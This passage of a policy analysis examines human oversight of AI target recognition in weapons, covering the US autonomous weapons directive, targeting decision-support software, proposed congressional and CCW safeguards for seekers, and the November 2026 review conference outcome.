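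Under either approach, approval to attack one launcher does not make it lawful for the seeker to attack another, because the approval rested on checks of the first vehicle. The attack on the second would be lawful only if someone had also assessed the whole search area, and staff who thought they were approving an attack on one launcher may not have done that.

In normal use, Sari reports, the crew assigns a particular target to each SPICE-250 bomb. The manufacturer lets customers decide, through their policy and rules of engagement, whether a bomb that can't find its target may attack something else. An officer who permits a substitute target changes what needs to be verified, even though the weapon is the same.

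### What the US directive requires

Directive 3000.09 is a Department of Defense policy, so the department can change it without Congress. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment where a force uses the weapon. Operators don't need constant control of the weapon. This flexibility makes sense for a rule that covers both a ship's defensive gun and a drone over a city, but an officer can't tell from the phrase alone whether a 20-second check is enough.

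The design requirements are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, including which actions they take and which the system takes. The display must give clear feedback on the system's status, and operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant staff must also be able to understand and audit the technology and its data sources. None of this expressly requires the display to show the image behind a label, which an operator would need most to reject that label.

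The directive requires the Pentagon to test these weapons under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, but it sets no minimum accuracy. Its definition of failure includes jamming and decoys as possible causes, so a test on clear images of parked launchers wouldn't be enough. Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram an AI system with new data, and the responsible service must watch for changes in the operating environment that require more testing. For example, a seeker tested in summer might need another test before a crew uses it in snow.

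A weapon must stop or request operator input if it can't stay within its commander's limits. This rule controls where and when a seeker attacks better than it controls what the seeker hits. If a drone mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher within its search area and time limit, it may never detect the error and so never stop or request input.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, along with the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets.

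The directive exempts four groups from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against equipment
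- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming

The defensive exemptions suit weapons such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because a person has little time to check each missile and few civilian objects fly at a warship that way. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A war might create such a need for many weapons at once, and the directive doesn't limit how often the deputy secretary may grant waivers.

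An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its software, mission, surroundings or targets take it outside the earlier approval. Retraining a seeker to recognise snow-covered launchers might or might not require one. If every retraining required a new review, developers would have a reason to leave an outdated model in service.

### Lock-on after launch in the glossary

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, so the definitions in the directive's glossary help determine which weapons do. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", which can be one particular formation of enemy tanks but not a general class of target or a particular model of tank. A drone that searches for any launcher is therefore not semi-autonomous, even if its search area is reduced.

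A missile that locks on after launch is semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view. For example, it is semi-autonomous when the crew fires it at a launcher that a drone is still watching. If the crew fires the same missile into a valley to attack whatever target it finds, it is autonomous, and commanders may not use it that way without the approval required for such weapons.

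Maximising a probability only means making it as high as possible, and the glossary sets no minimum. Suppose three launchers of the same type are in the area where the seeker will switch on, and only one is an approved target. The crew waits for a fresh position report, which narrows the area enough to exclude one of the unapproved launchers. If the seeker is equally likely to find any launcher in the area, the chance of attacking the right one has risen from 33% to only 50%, even though the crew may have done all it could.

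The missile no longer fits the definition on a strict reading, because the operator hasn't kept control over which launcher it attacks, but good tactics are enough for it to fit on a lenient one. Setting a minimum probability, or a maximum age for the last position report, would settle the question better than either reading.

### Does decision support really fall outside?

The directive applies only to weapon systems, which appears to exclude the Maven Smart System because it proposes targets but doesn't fire anything. If so, the directive's rules on testing, displays and senior review don't protect people from a wrong label in Maven, even though that label may lead to far more attacks than any one seeker could make.

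Sari also treats decision support as separate from weapons, because a person makes at least one decision between the software's output and the use of force. The argument for this separation is that the person can reject a bad recommendation. That argument depends on how well the person actually checks the recommendation, and no public test shows how many wrong labels such checks catch.

The boundary is also less firm than the exclusion suggests. The directive uses the definition of "weapon system" in the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which includes the equipment, people and services that a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. The directive's own glossary counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it uses autonomy to point out possible targets to operators or to rank the ones they select. Maven does much the same work, so whether the directive covers it depends on whether it is part of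 a weapon.

Maven is probably not part of a weapon when it produces coordinates and a soldier reads them to a rocket crew, because the launcher would work just as well with coordinates from a scout. In the configuration that Palantir described to Janes, however, the software sends an approved target directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to release the missile. The software and the aircraft then work much more like one system. If software assigned targets to drones and the drones attacked without anyone's approval, the combination would select and engage targets by itself, and it would be hard to argue that the software was not part of the weapon.

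Treating decision support as a weapon would fix only part of the problem. Even if the Pentagon accepted that the second arrangement was a weapon system, it would probably be semi-autonomous, because a person still selects the target. The testing and display rules would then apply, but the senior review would not, even if an officer spent only two seconds approving each target.

The exclusion affects only this directive. The people who plan an attack have a duty to verify its targets whatever software they use, so an officer can't defend a careless approval by pointing out that Maven isn't a weapon.

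### The revision and the defence bill

The June 2026 memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive was part of a wider order for the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. Weaver (2026) reported the order on 8 June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. Just Security still described the update as pending on 24 July. The deadline fell around the start of September, and no replacement for the 2023 text appears to be public.

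The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, since it approved a new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, as NDTV reported. But it cleared the 2023 directive for public release, so keeping a successor secret would be a marked change.

Just Security argues for clearer definitions instead of a complete rewrite. It wants the Pentagon to explain how narrow a "specific target group" must be and how the directive classifies AI that plans and carries out several steps of an attack from outside the weapon. The second request matters more for Maven, because a revision that clarified only what seekers may do would leave the policy on most machine-proposed targets unchanged.

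Congress is considering its own measures in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, for the 2027 budget year. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version 18 to 9 on 12 June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The bill would allow the Pentagon to create a separate command for autonomous systems and direct it to build a department-wide base for AI agents. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also covers the committee stage. The committee's vote does not give any of these rules legal force.

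The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes the bill's programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and weaknesses across the department. The programme would cover AI in general, so it could include wrong labels in Maven as well as faults in a seeker. It would help people learn from mistakes, but wouldn't require anyone to check a target before an attack.

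The Senate had not begun debating its version by then. A vote to start debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the president's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget. AI was apparently not the obstacle; *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes innovation as a relatively uncontroversial part of bills that otherwise try to rein in the Pentagon. For any of these provisions to become law, the Senate still had to pass its bill, and both chambers then had to agree on one text and send it to the president.

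## Oversight proposed for off-board systems

The US directive on autonomous weapons probably doesn't cover software that only proposes targets, so safeguards for such software depend mostly on how each headquarters organises its reviews. Officers, software companies and members of Congress have suggested improvements, but no published test appears to show how many more wrong labels any of these changes would catch in a working targeting cell.

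### Decisions a person has to make

The simplest proposal is a rule that certain steps can't go ahead until a person acts. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that doctrine should specify the points in the targeting process where a person must intervene. Otherwise, software could detect something and choose a weapon to use against it before anyone had looked at the target.

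Crifasi also rejects methods whose choice of target can't be explained, such as random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. This rule would be hard to apply consistently, because he recommends deep learning for recognising targets, and a deep network's label of "launcher" is no easier to explain than a random forest's. The person at the decision point would still need evidence from outside the model.

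The time human verification takes depends on what the person has to establish. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula recalls planners telling him in 2015 that approval for a strike in Syria could take over 45 days. He blames rules that, for some targets, required complete certainty of no collateral damage. If the rule is only that someone must approve each label, an analyst can comply by clicking "accept", which takes a second and adds almost no protection.

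### Evidence from outside the model

A rule can instead specify what the person must consult. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, which its engineers described to the magazine, requires operators to search chosen data sets for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian buildings within a set distance of a proposed target. The global no-strike list is always included. The customer chooses the other data sets, the distance, and how many times staff must run the check. Palantir also sees potential in adding phone locations and recent photographs, because the no-strike list can be out of date.

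A search out to 100 metres from the launcher will miss a clinic 150 metres away. A search out to 200 metres will find it, but it covers four times the area, so in a town it may return about four times as many entries for someone to read. The check also doesn't test whether the model has identified the launcher correctly. If the model has mislabelled a timber lorry in an empty forest as a launcher, the search will find no civilian buildings, and staff may take that as support for the attack.

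Testing the label requires a second source that doesn't depend on the model. Denmark's military manual comes close to requiring one, since it favors independent types of intelligence. Finding a radio intercept or a recent satellite image may take a few minutes if it is already in the file, but if a drone has to fly past again, the launcher may leave before it does. In the earlier example, separate evidence raised the share of correct alerts from 42% to 81%.

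Checking the age of the data takes less work, because software can compare dates automatically. But people can ignore a warning, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike. A stricter design would block approval until someone had looked at a recent image or recorded why they couldn't.

If most records were old, such a block would stop much of an opening campaign, so staff would need to update the records beforehand. If comparing each target with a recent image took 15 minutes, checking 1,000 fixed targets would take 250 hours. Twenty analysts working 12-hour shifts could finish in little more than a day.

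Deptula welcomes tools that check for civilians but doubts their value in a war with China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, many of them far from civilians. An unnamed defence official told the magazine that jamming could still send weapons off course into civilian areas, so even small reductions in harm would be worth pursuing. Deptula's point is persuasive for a buried command post but less so for a launcher that uses public roads and looks like a timber lorry from above.

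### Showing doubt and leaving time to act on it

A reviewer can't question a weak target label if the display doesn't show how weak it is. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, according to the Arms Control Association. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, under which uncertain or anomalous outputs would go to people for additional review.

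For the launcher, a useful display might include the original image, its date, and the number of separate sources that identify the object as a launcher, excluding repeated reports. An operator could read this in seconds. The model's score could still mislead if it wasn't calibrated for the area. Showing how often similar alerts in that area had been correct would be better, but someone would first have to measure that rate.

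None of the bills limits how many targets a person may review. Just Security asks whether operators can exercise independent judgement when they must validate hundreds of recommendations under time pressure, and notes that the proposals don't specify how much time operators need. It adds that the US military tends to resist limits on the pace of its operations.

A force could set a minimum review time for each target and keep most of the speed if it gave up some of the savings in staff. If each review took ten minutes, 20 reviewers working 12-hour shifts could check 1,440 targets a day, well short of the 5,000 that Maven can reportedly process. Checking all 5,000 would take about 70 reviewers, still a small fraction of the 2,000 people in the 2003 targeting cell.

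### A controller that decides what people check

Another way to reduce the workload is to let software choose which targets need closer review. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, which Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff wrote at the US Army War College around 2022, proposes a controller that does this. They worry that a satellite pass could produce thousands of possible targets within seconds, and that many would wait in a queue while analysts inspected every one.

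Their controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories instead of switching from one to the other at a fixed line. It works as follows:

1. The detector labels an object and gives a confidence score, here on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. The commander sets a dial for risk tolerance on the same scale. The setting might be low in a crowded town and high if the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops.
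3. The controller converts both numbers into degrees of "low", "moderate" and "high". For example, a tolerance of 33 is half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high.
4. It applies nine rules, one for each combination of the two inputs. Low confidence with low tolerance calls for maximum human involvement, moderate with moderate for a moderate level, and high with high for the minimum.
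5. It averages the rules that apply, counting minimum involvement as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1. A result below 0.25 means minimum oversight, one above 0.75 means maximum, and anything between means moderate.

When confidence is 66 and tolerance is 33, four rules apply with equal weight. If raising confidence or tolerance never increases oversight, the rules' average output must lie between 0.25 and 0.75, so the target gets moderate oversight.

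Under maximum oversight, a person verifies the software's output at every stage, including the detection, the choice of weapon, and the assessment of danger to civilians and friendly forces. Under minimum oversight, software completes all these stages by itself. Under moderate oversight, it does the same, but a person inspects the output when the detector's confidence or the danger assessment fails to meet a strict threshold. At every level, an officer makes the final decision to attack. To prevent a queue at that stage, Lowrance and colleagues suggest letting several officers authorise attacks and letting busy headquarters pass targets to others.

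Lowrance and colleagues report no test results in the paper and leave experiments to future work, so nobody has shown that the controller saves time without letting more errors through.

### When the model is confidently wrong

The controller directs people's attention to uncertain labels, which makes sense if the model's wrong labels are mostly uncertain. But if snow makes a crane look exactly like a launcher, the model may label it a launcher with a score of 95. With a high risk tolerance, the target would then skip every human check except the final one.

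The earlier example had 90 true alerts and 198 false ones. Suppose 80 of the true alerts have high confidence, and the controller lets high-confidence alerts skip the reviewer who has separate evidence. The table compares an ordinary day, when 40 false alerts also have high confidence, with a snowy day, when 120 do.

| | Alerts reviewed | True alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Share that is right |
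|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 288 | about 86 | about 20 | 81% |
| Controller, ordinary day | 168 | about 90 | about 56 | 62% |
| Controller, snowy day | 88 | about 90 | about 128 | 41% |

On the snowy day, the controller orders about half as many reviews as on the ordinary day, even though the model makes more confident mistakes. The authorising officer is therefore the first person to consider most of the labels. If that officer does no better than the earlier reviewer who saw only the model's image, the share that is right rises to only 53%.

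Lowrance and colleagues recognise that a detector trained on exposed targets in summer will probably make mistakes with partly hidden ones in winter. But they treat the detector's score as the probability that its label is right. The score can't be trusted as a probability in unfamiliar conditions, and the controller has no other input that would reveal the problem.

The design allows for more inputs, so developers could add a measure of how much an image differs from the training images. A headquarters could also send a random tenth of the high-confidence alerts to a reviewer who has separate evidence. On the snowy day, the reviewer would check 20 extra alerts and reject about 11, which would clearly show that something was wrong.

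The risk dial has a different problem, because it combines the risk of delay with the risk of error. A commander whose troops are under fire may turn it up to protect them, but much of the added risk of error falls on people such as the driver of a mislabelled lorry.

Lowrance and colleagues suggest that a later version of the controller could learn how much oversight to require from whether people corrected its earlier decisions. This would work only if people noticed the mistakes. If tired reviewers accepted nearly everything, the controller would learn to require less review.

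### Records and planted errors

Several bills would require better records. Senator Mark Kelly's would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, and Senator Adam Schiff's would distinguish human actions from machine ones and create repositories of failures. Just Security objects that the bills give little guidance on what investigators would need to reconstruct a decision. Software could automatically save the image on the screen, the reviewer's choice and how long the reviewer took, with almost no added work.

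These records would expose a reviewer who spent two seconds on each target, but they couldn't show whether the reviewer was right.

A targeting cell could test its reviewers by planting cases such as a crane labelled as a launcher, a launcher with no box around it, and a school with an outdated military record. Airport security already does this with software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. At the rates given earlier, a reviewer with separate evidence would accept about 5 of 50 planted false labels, and a reviewer with only the model's image would accept about 30.

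No bill described by Just Security appears to require tests of how often reviewers accept wrong labels. The closest published proposal, from Lowrance and colleagues, is for analysts to spot-check sensor images without any cues from the AI. These checks would find targets that the model missed, which developers could use to retrain it, but they wouldn't measure how often reviewers accept wrong labels.

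If one case in 20 were planted, reviewers would have about 5% more work. The greater drawback is the risk that a planted target could end up on a real target list. Software would have to remove each planted target as soon as the reviewer answered, and a cautious force might plant cases only in exercises or in a separate copy of the system.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

All these measures work best if people review a target before software acts on it. But according to the Bloomberg report on NDTV, the April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine describes an expected shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor. A new chapter on the future of targeting says the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

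The doctrine also warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It holds commanders responsible for complying with the law of war whatever automated tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but, according to Bloomberg, doesn't supply them. The warning is sensible, but a reviewer also needs to know what to check and when to stop an attack.

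The doctrine also suggests that AI could corroborate a target by comparing data from several platforms. This would help if the platforms had observed the target separately, but not if their reports all repeated one drone's label.

The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but the reply doesn't specify which decisions are critical. If approving a strike counts as critical but nominating a target doesn't, software could initiate most of the process without contradicting the Pentagon's statement.

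The document is unclassified but not public. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check whether the new edition sets any detailed requirements for human review.

### Should targeting software be tested like a weapon?

The House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons to software that supports or materially influences decisions to use force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this would include software for planning operations, developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending attacks. The Senate's version also covers AI used in targeting. According to Just Security, it would require reviews before development and before fielding, realistic tests, and staff training in how to question or override the software.

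Supporters argue that such software can affect who gets killed even if it never fires a weapon. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning involves many specialists who check one another's work, but people can barely see how an AI system reaches its recommendation.

International lawyers make a similar case under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The chapter *Article 36*, in the 2020 *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, argues that decision-support systems help shape how states fight even if they don't carry out attacks by themselves. The treaty doesn't define "weapons, means or methods", so states can disagree about whether the terms cover targeting software.

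Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, because the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use. This is a good argument for checking early whether each entry in a target list links back to its original image. It is less convincing for detectors, because soldiers and developers have improved them during exercises.

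William Bender, a retired Air Force general and former chief information officer, supports congressional oversight but worries that controls could constrain useful tools and that officials might be too slow to loosen them as the tools improve. *Beyond Targeting*, another study from Georgetown's CSET, recommends that operators and engineers develop software together and that forces use it in command centres during real operations so engineers get feedback.

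Slow reviews could also put civilians at risk. If developers retrained a detector every two weeks but each review took 12 weeks, analysts would be using a model six versions behind the latest one. If the newer versions had learned to recognise cranes in snow, analysts would keep seeing cranes mislabelled until the review ended.

This is a reason to speed up reviews of the software rather than exempt it from them. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that a Pentagon instruction issued in September 2026 connects operational evaluation to the automated systems that deliver software updates. For counter-drone weapons, the Pentagon has told the services to repeat a safety review only if a material change creates a new risk, and generally to finish legal reviews within 10 days, according to an announcement carried by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department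 of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

Targeting software could follow a similar arrangement. Every new detector would have to pass an automated test on images that developers haven't seen and whose contents testers know. Testers would repeat the slower trials with human reviewers when a change affected the target types, the region or what reviewers see on their screens. The automated test alone wouldn't be enough, because a more accurate detector might make its reviewers less careful.

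The Senate committee's text assigns these tests to the Pentagon's operational testing office, but the Arms Control Association reports that the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. CSET recommends putting data and evaluation teams in the combatant commands, where they could test a model on local terrain.

Congress may still drop or weaken these requirements. As of 17 November 2026, it had yet to negotiate and pass a final defence bill, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

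## Oversight proposed for onboard seekers

A headquarters can add a reviewer to catch wrong labels, but nobody can review a match made by a seeker that is out of radio contact. Proposals for seekers therefore either set limits before launch on what the weapon can attack or provide a way to stop it in flight.

The most detailed proposals come from talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to September 2026, a group of government experts worked there on the contents of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

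### Limits on what a seeker may attack

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that autonomous weapons should attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and they can lose that status when these change. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes.

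This rule reduces the risk that a seeker attacks an object it has recognised correctly but that the force may not lawfully attack. It would have ruled out the Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia if the drone was aiming at propane tanks, because propane tanks at a petrol station aren't military by nature. It doesn't protect the driver of a timber lorry that the seeker mistakes for a launcher, or the patients in a clinic beside a real launcher. It also has a military drawback, because armies carry soldiers and ammunition in ordinary vans, and a seeker couldn't attack those vans even when the law allowed it.

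The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Its draft covers any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. Its main argument is that soldiers become protected as soon as they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A seeker could recognise an enemy uniform perfectly and still kill someone who had just put down a rifle. The ICRC adds that police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire these weapons. The ban would not protect people inside a vehicle that the seeker attacks as an object.

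Bode and Watts made both of these recommendations in 2023 and also proposed prohibiting machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions, because it could make particular attacks harder to predict and explain. That would remove the errors of learned identification, but it would also rule out most seekers that recognise vehicles by camera. The ban seems broader than this reason justifies. Once a model's training is finished, it normally gives the same answer each time it processes the same image, so testers can measure its errors, although combat may produce images unlike any in the test. The case for a ban is stronger for weapons that keep learning in use. Lundgren and Wood think such a weapon almost certainly couldn't pass the testing that armed forces need to do before fielding it.

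### Limits on area, time and number

The expert group recommended limits on target types, duration and scope in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). Bode and Watts also propose keeping loitering munitions that work autonomously out of populated areas.

These limits reduce the number of civilian lookalikes a seeker can encounter, which lowers the chance of a false match. A shorter search also leaves less time for the crew's information about civilians to go out of date.

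Restricting where a seeker may be used does not make it better at telling a crane from a launcher. A ban on use in populated areas could protect an apartment building but not loggers on a remote forest road. Negotiators would also have to define "populated". If it meant inside a town boundary, a crew could program that boundary into a drone, and investigators could check it afterwards. A definition based on how many people are actually present would protect the loggers too, but only if the crew knew they were there.

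A limit on the number of attacks is most useful when a seeker's errors cluster. On the snowy day in the earlier example, a drone searching among 10 lookalikes had an 81% chance of a false match. If a crew sends six drones at once to six such areas and none contains a launcher, the drones will attack about five civilian vehicles on average. If the crew sends one drone at a time and stops after the first mistake, it will attack at most one. To do this, the crew needs another drone or a patrol to see what each one hit.

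### Testing the seeker, then testing it again

The ICRC's comments show that the experts' July 2026 draft called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". Mexico's delegate argued in a debate on 2 September that tests must reflect how unpredictable combat is, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026).

Testing can show a commander how often a seeker makes mistakes and in which conditions, but it takes many trials. If a seeker passes 149 different lookalikes without a false match, testers can be 95% confident only that its false-match rate is below 2%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, they need about 600 lookalikes and no false matches. They would have to repeat the trials in snow, at night and in any other conditions where the force plans to use the weapon. Even then, the enemy could introduce a decoy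 that the tests did not include.

A change to the model can make the results out of date. Delegates also discussed legal reviews of later modifications, and Mexico shared Belgium's concern about the word "substantial", which would apparently have limited those reviews to large changes. The concern is reasonable, because adding "fuel tank" to a seeker's list of targets might take one line of code but could lead it to attack a village's fuel supply. The effect of a change would be a more practical trigger for review than its size. Developers could rerun an automated test after every retraining, and lawyers could repeat their review whenever the target classes or the intended region changed.

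### Safeguards in flight

People can't anticipate everything that will happen after launch, so some proposals require a further check before impact. Bode and Watts want states to preserve "real-time, direct human assessment" of each targeting decision. If an attack needs an operator's consent, the operator can refuse to strike a lookalike, or a real launcher with a bus beside it, if the picture is clear enough and arrives in time. A link that only lets the operator cancel the attack protects less, because the attack goes ahead unless someone notices the error.

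A self-deactivating weapon stops searching when it reaches a limit of time or area, and it needs no data link to do so. The limit is meant to keep the weapon from acting on the crew's approval after the information behind that approval is out of date. The CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996 already sets a rule of this kind. No more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and with a backup deactivation feature, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. States could set a similar maximum failure rate for seekers, measured over minutes or hours. Self-deactivation would not prevent a false match made before the limit.

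A seeker can also abort when its confidence falls. Suppose it falsely matches 2% of lookalikes at a distance, and a second look at close range rejects three-quarters of those false matches. The false-match rate falls to 0.5%, the same gain as from the stricter threshold in the earlier example. The improvement would be smaller if the same feature caused false matches at both distances, as could happen with a good decoy. The second look would also reject some real launchers.

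### Can a rule require a link under jamming?

A rule that operators must be able to stop any attack up to the moment of impact would exclude many weapons already in use. Requiring consent would also block most correct attacks under heavy jamming, as in the earlier example. A country fighting for survival would be unlikely to accept that restriction.

A more workable rule would require a person to pick out the specific object while the link still works, then allow the weapon to finish the attack alone. Many Ukrainian crews already operate this way. The rule stops the seeker from choosing among lookalikes, though the operator can still mark the wrong vehicle. It is much harder to follow with a long-range drone that loses its link an hour before it reaches the target. A drone that trails an optical fibre avoids radio jamming, but the fibre's length limits its range.

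A cancellation command is also easier to send than video. If the command needs only a thousandth as many bits per second, the transmitter can put 1,000 times as much energy into each bit, which helps the drone pick the signal out of the jamming. The drone might still receive a cancellation when it can't send back pictures. Without pictures, someone other than the operator would have to notice the targeting error, and the drone would have to confirm that the command was genuine so that the enemy couldn't cancel its attacks.

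States could also require a link only where civilians are likely. A weapon could then search for warships on the open sea without a link but would need an operator's consent near a town. This applies the strictest rule where a human check is most valuable, but it also gives the enemy a reason to park launchers in towns and jam the area around them.

### Evidence after the weapon is destroyed

To learn why a seeker attacked a lorry, investigators would want the image it matched, the match score and the settings the crew loaded. The explosion will often destroy the weapon's copy of all three, but the crew's equipment can still easily record the target classes, search area, time limit, threshold and model version, without a radio link. Investigators could then run the same model on pictures of similar lorries and see whether it labels them as launchers.

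The matched image survives reliably only if the weapon transmits it. A compressed 50-kilobyte image takes four seconds to send over a 100-kilobit-per-second link. A drone flying at 50 m/s covers 200 metres in that time, so it could send the image from 2 km away, before the jamming is at its worst. A missile flying at 250 m/s would cover a kilometre in the same time.

Wreckage sometimes helps, but it did so after the Zaporizhzhia attack only because the drones' computers were unencrypted. Armies have good reason to encrypt them, since an enemy who knows what a seeker looks for can try to evade it. Outsiders must then rely on the attacking state to release the data, which could take a long time, as the Pentagon's delay in publishing its Minab investigation shows.

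### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The July draft would have required lethal autonomous weapons to be traceable, which would have given states a reason to keep such records. According to the ICRC, it would also have required them to be predictable, reliable and explainable. The group dropped all four terms from the text it adopted by consensus on 4 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

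The adopted text still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law, and it restricts systems that can't comply. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to states the following week. In an automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the text specifies how people exercise control and judgement and requires that they can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

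That requirement is weaker than one for reliability, because a commander could fully understand that a seeker attacks the wrong vehicle half the time. Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute in 2026, days before the group's final session, treated the four deleted qualities as the test for giving a machine part of the duty to verify a target. Under that test, an operator should be able to anticipate how the weapon will perform the task and explain afterwards how it did. Without those terms, the text gives less guidance on when a seeker is good enough.

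Removing references to design and development also matters for seekers, because developers choose the target classes and training images long before a commander sees the weapon. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), would have barred states from making or acquiring weapons that can't comply with the law of armed conflict, except for the smallest number necessary for training and developing countermeasures.

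The ICRC's two proposed additions don't appear to have succeeded either. The December draft included the limit to military objectives by nature, but the group had dropped it by July. The ICRC still called the July text a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty, and Human Rights Watch took the same view of the weaker September version.

States also disagree about what they accepted. Hepworth and colleagues note that the group had moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegations repeatedly complained that the newer phrase was vague, but Sari preferred to leave it undefined rather than adopt a poor definition. Turkey's statement shows the drawback of that approach. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the text doesn't require constant direct human control, and that one paragraph allows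 autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised. On that reading, an officer who approves a target class, an area and a time limit may already have exercised the necessary judgement, even if nobody sees the vehicle that the seeker attacks.

### Is existing law enough?

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient, according to bdnews24 (2026). Russia told the September meeting that the law of armed conflict fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing reason for further restrictions. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm the law is meant to prevent.

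This argument has some merit. Article 57 already requires feasible checks, whether a person or a machine performs them, and a seeker that observes the target late in the weapon's flight could prevent some mistakes. Detailed rules may also become outdated, and Sari warns that this will happen soon to rules based on today's division of work between people and machines.

Supporters of a treaty reply that general duties leave too much unspecified. According to the chair, some states see gaps in accountability because the law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines. Austria told the September meeting that, without a common rule, states would develop many national interpretations. States already disagree about how certain an attacker must be, and existing law sets no maximum search time or false-match rate. The ICRC would also limit targets to military objectives by nature, which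 would prohibit some attacks that are lawful now, so existing law can't substitute for that limit.

The case for a treaty is strongest for these specific limits, although a treaty may not change how armies behave. Russia had already joined Additional Protocol I when its drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and a new CCW protocol would bind only the states that accepted it. An agreed limit would still make violations easier to identify, because investigators can more easily establish that a drone searched for too long than that its crew skipped a feasible check.

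### The November 2026 review conference

By early September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the membership, according to a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots cited by Human Rights Watch. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries backed binding rules by the November conference. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, and a single objection can block a proposal because the CCW decides by consensus.

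The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. Member states gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews. It could become a binding protocol, but the mandate doesn't guarantee that. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites a Swiss broadcaster's report that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

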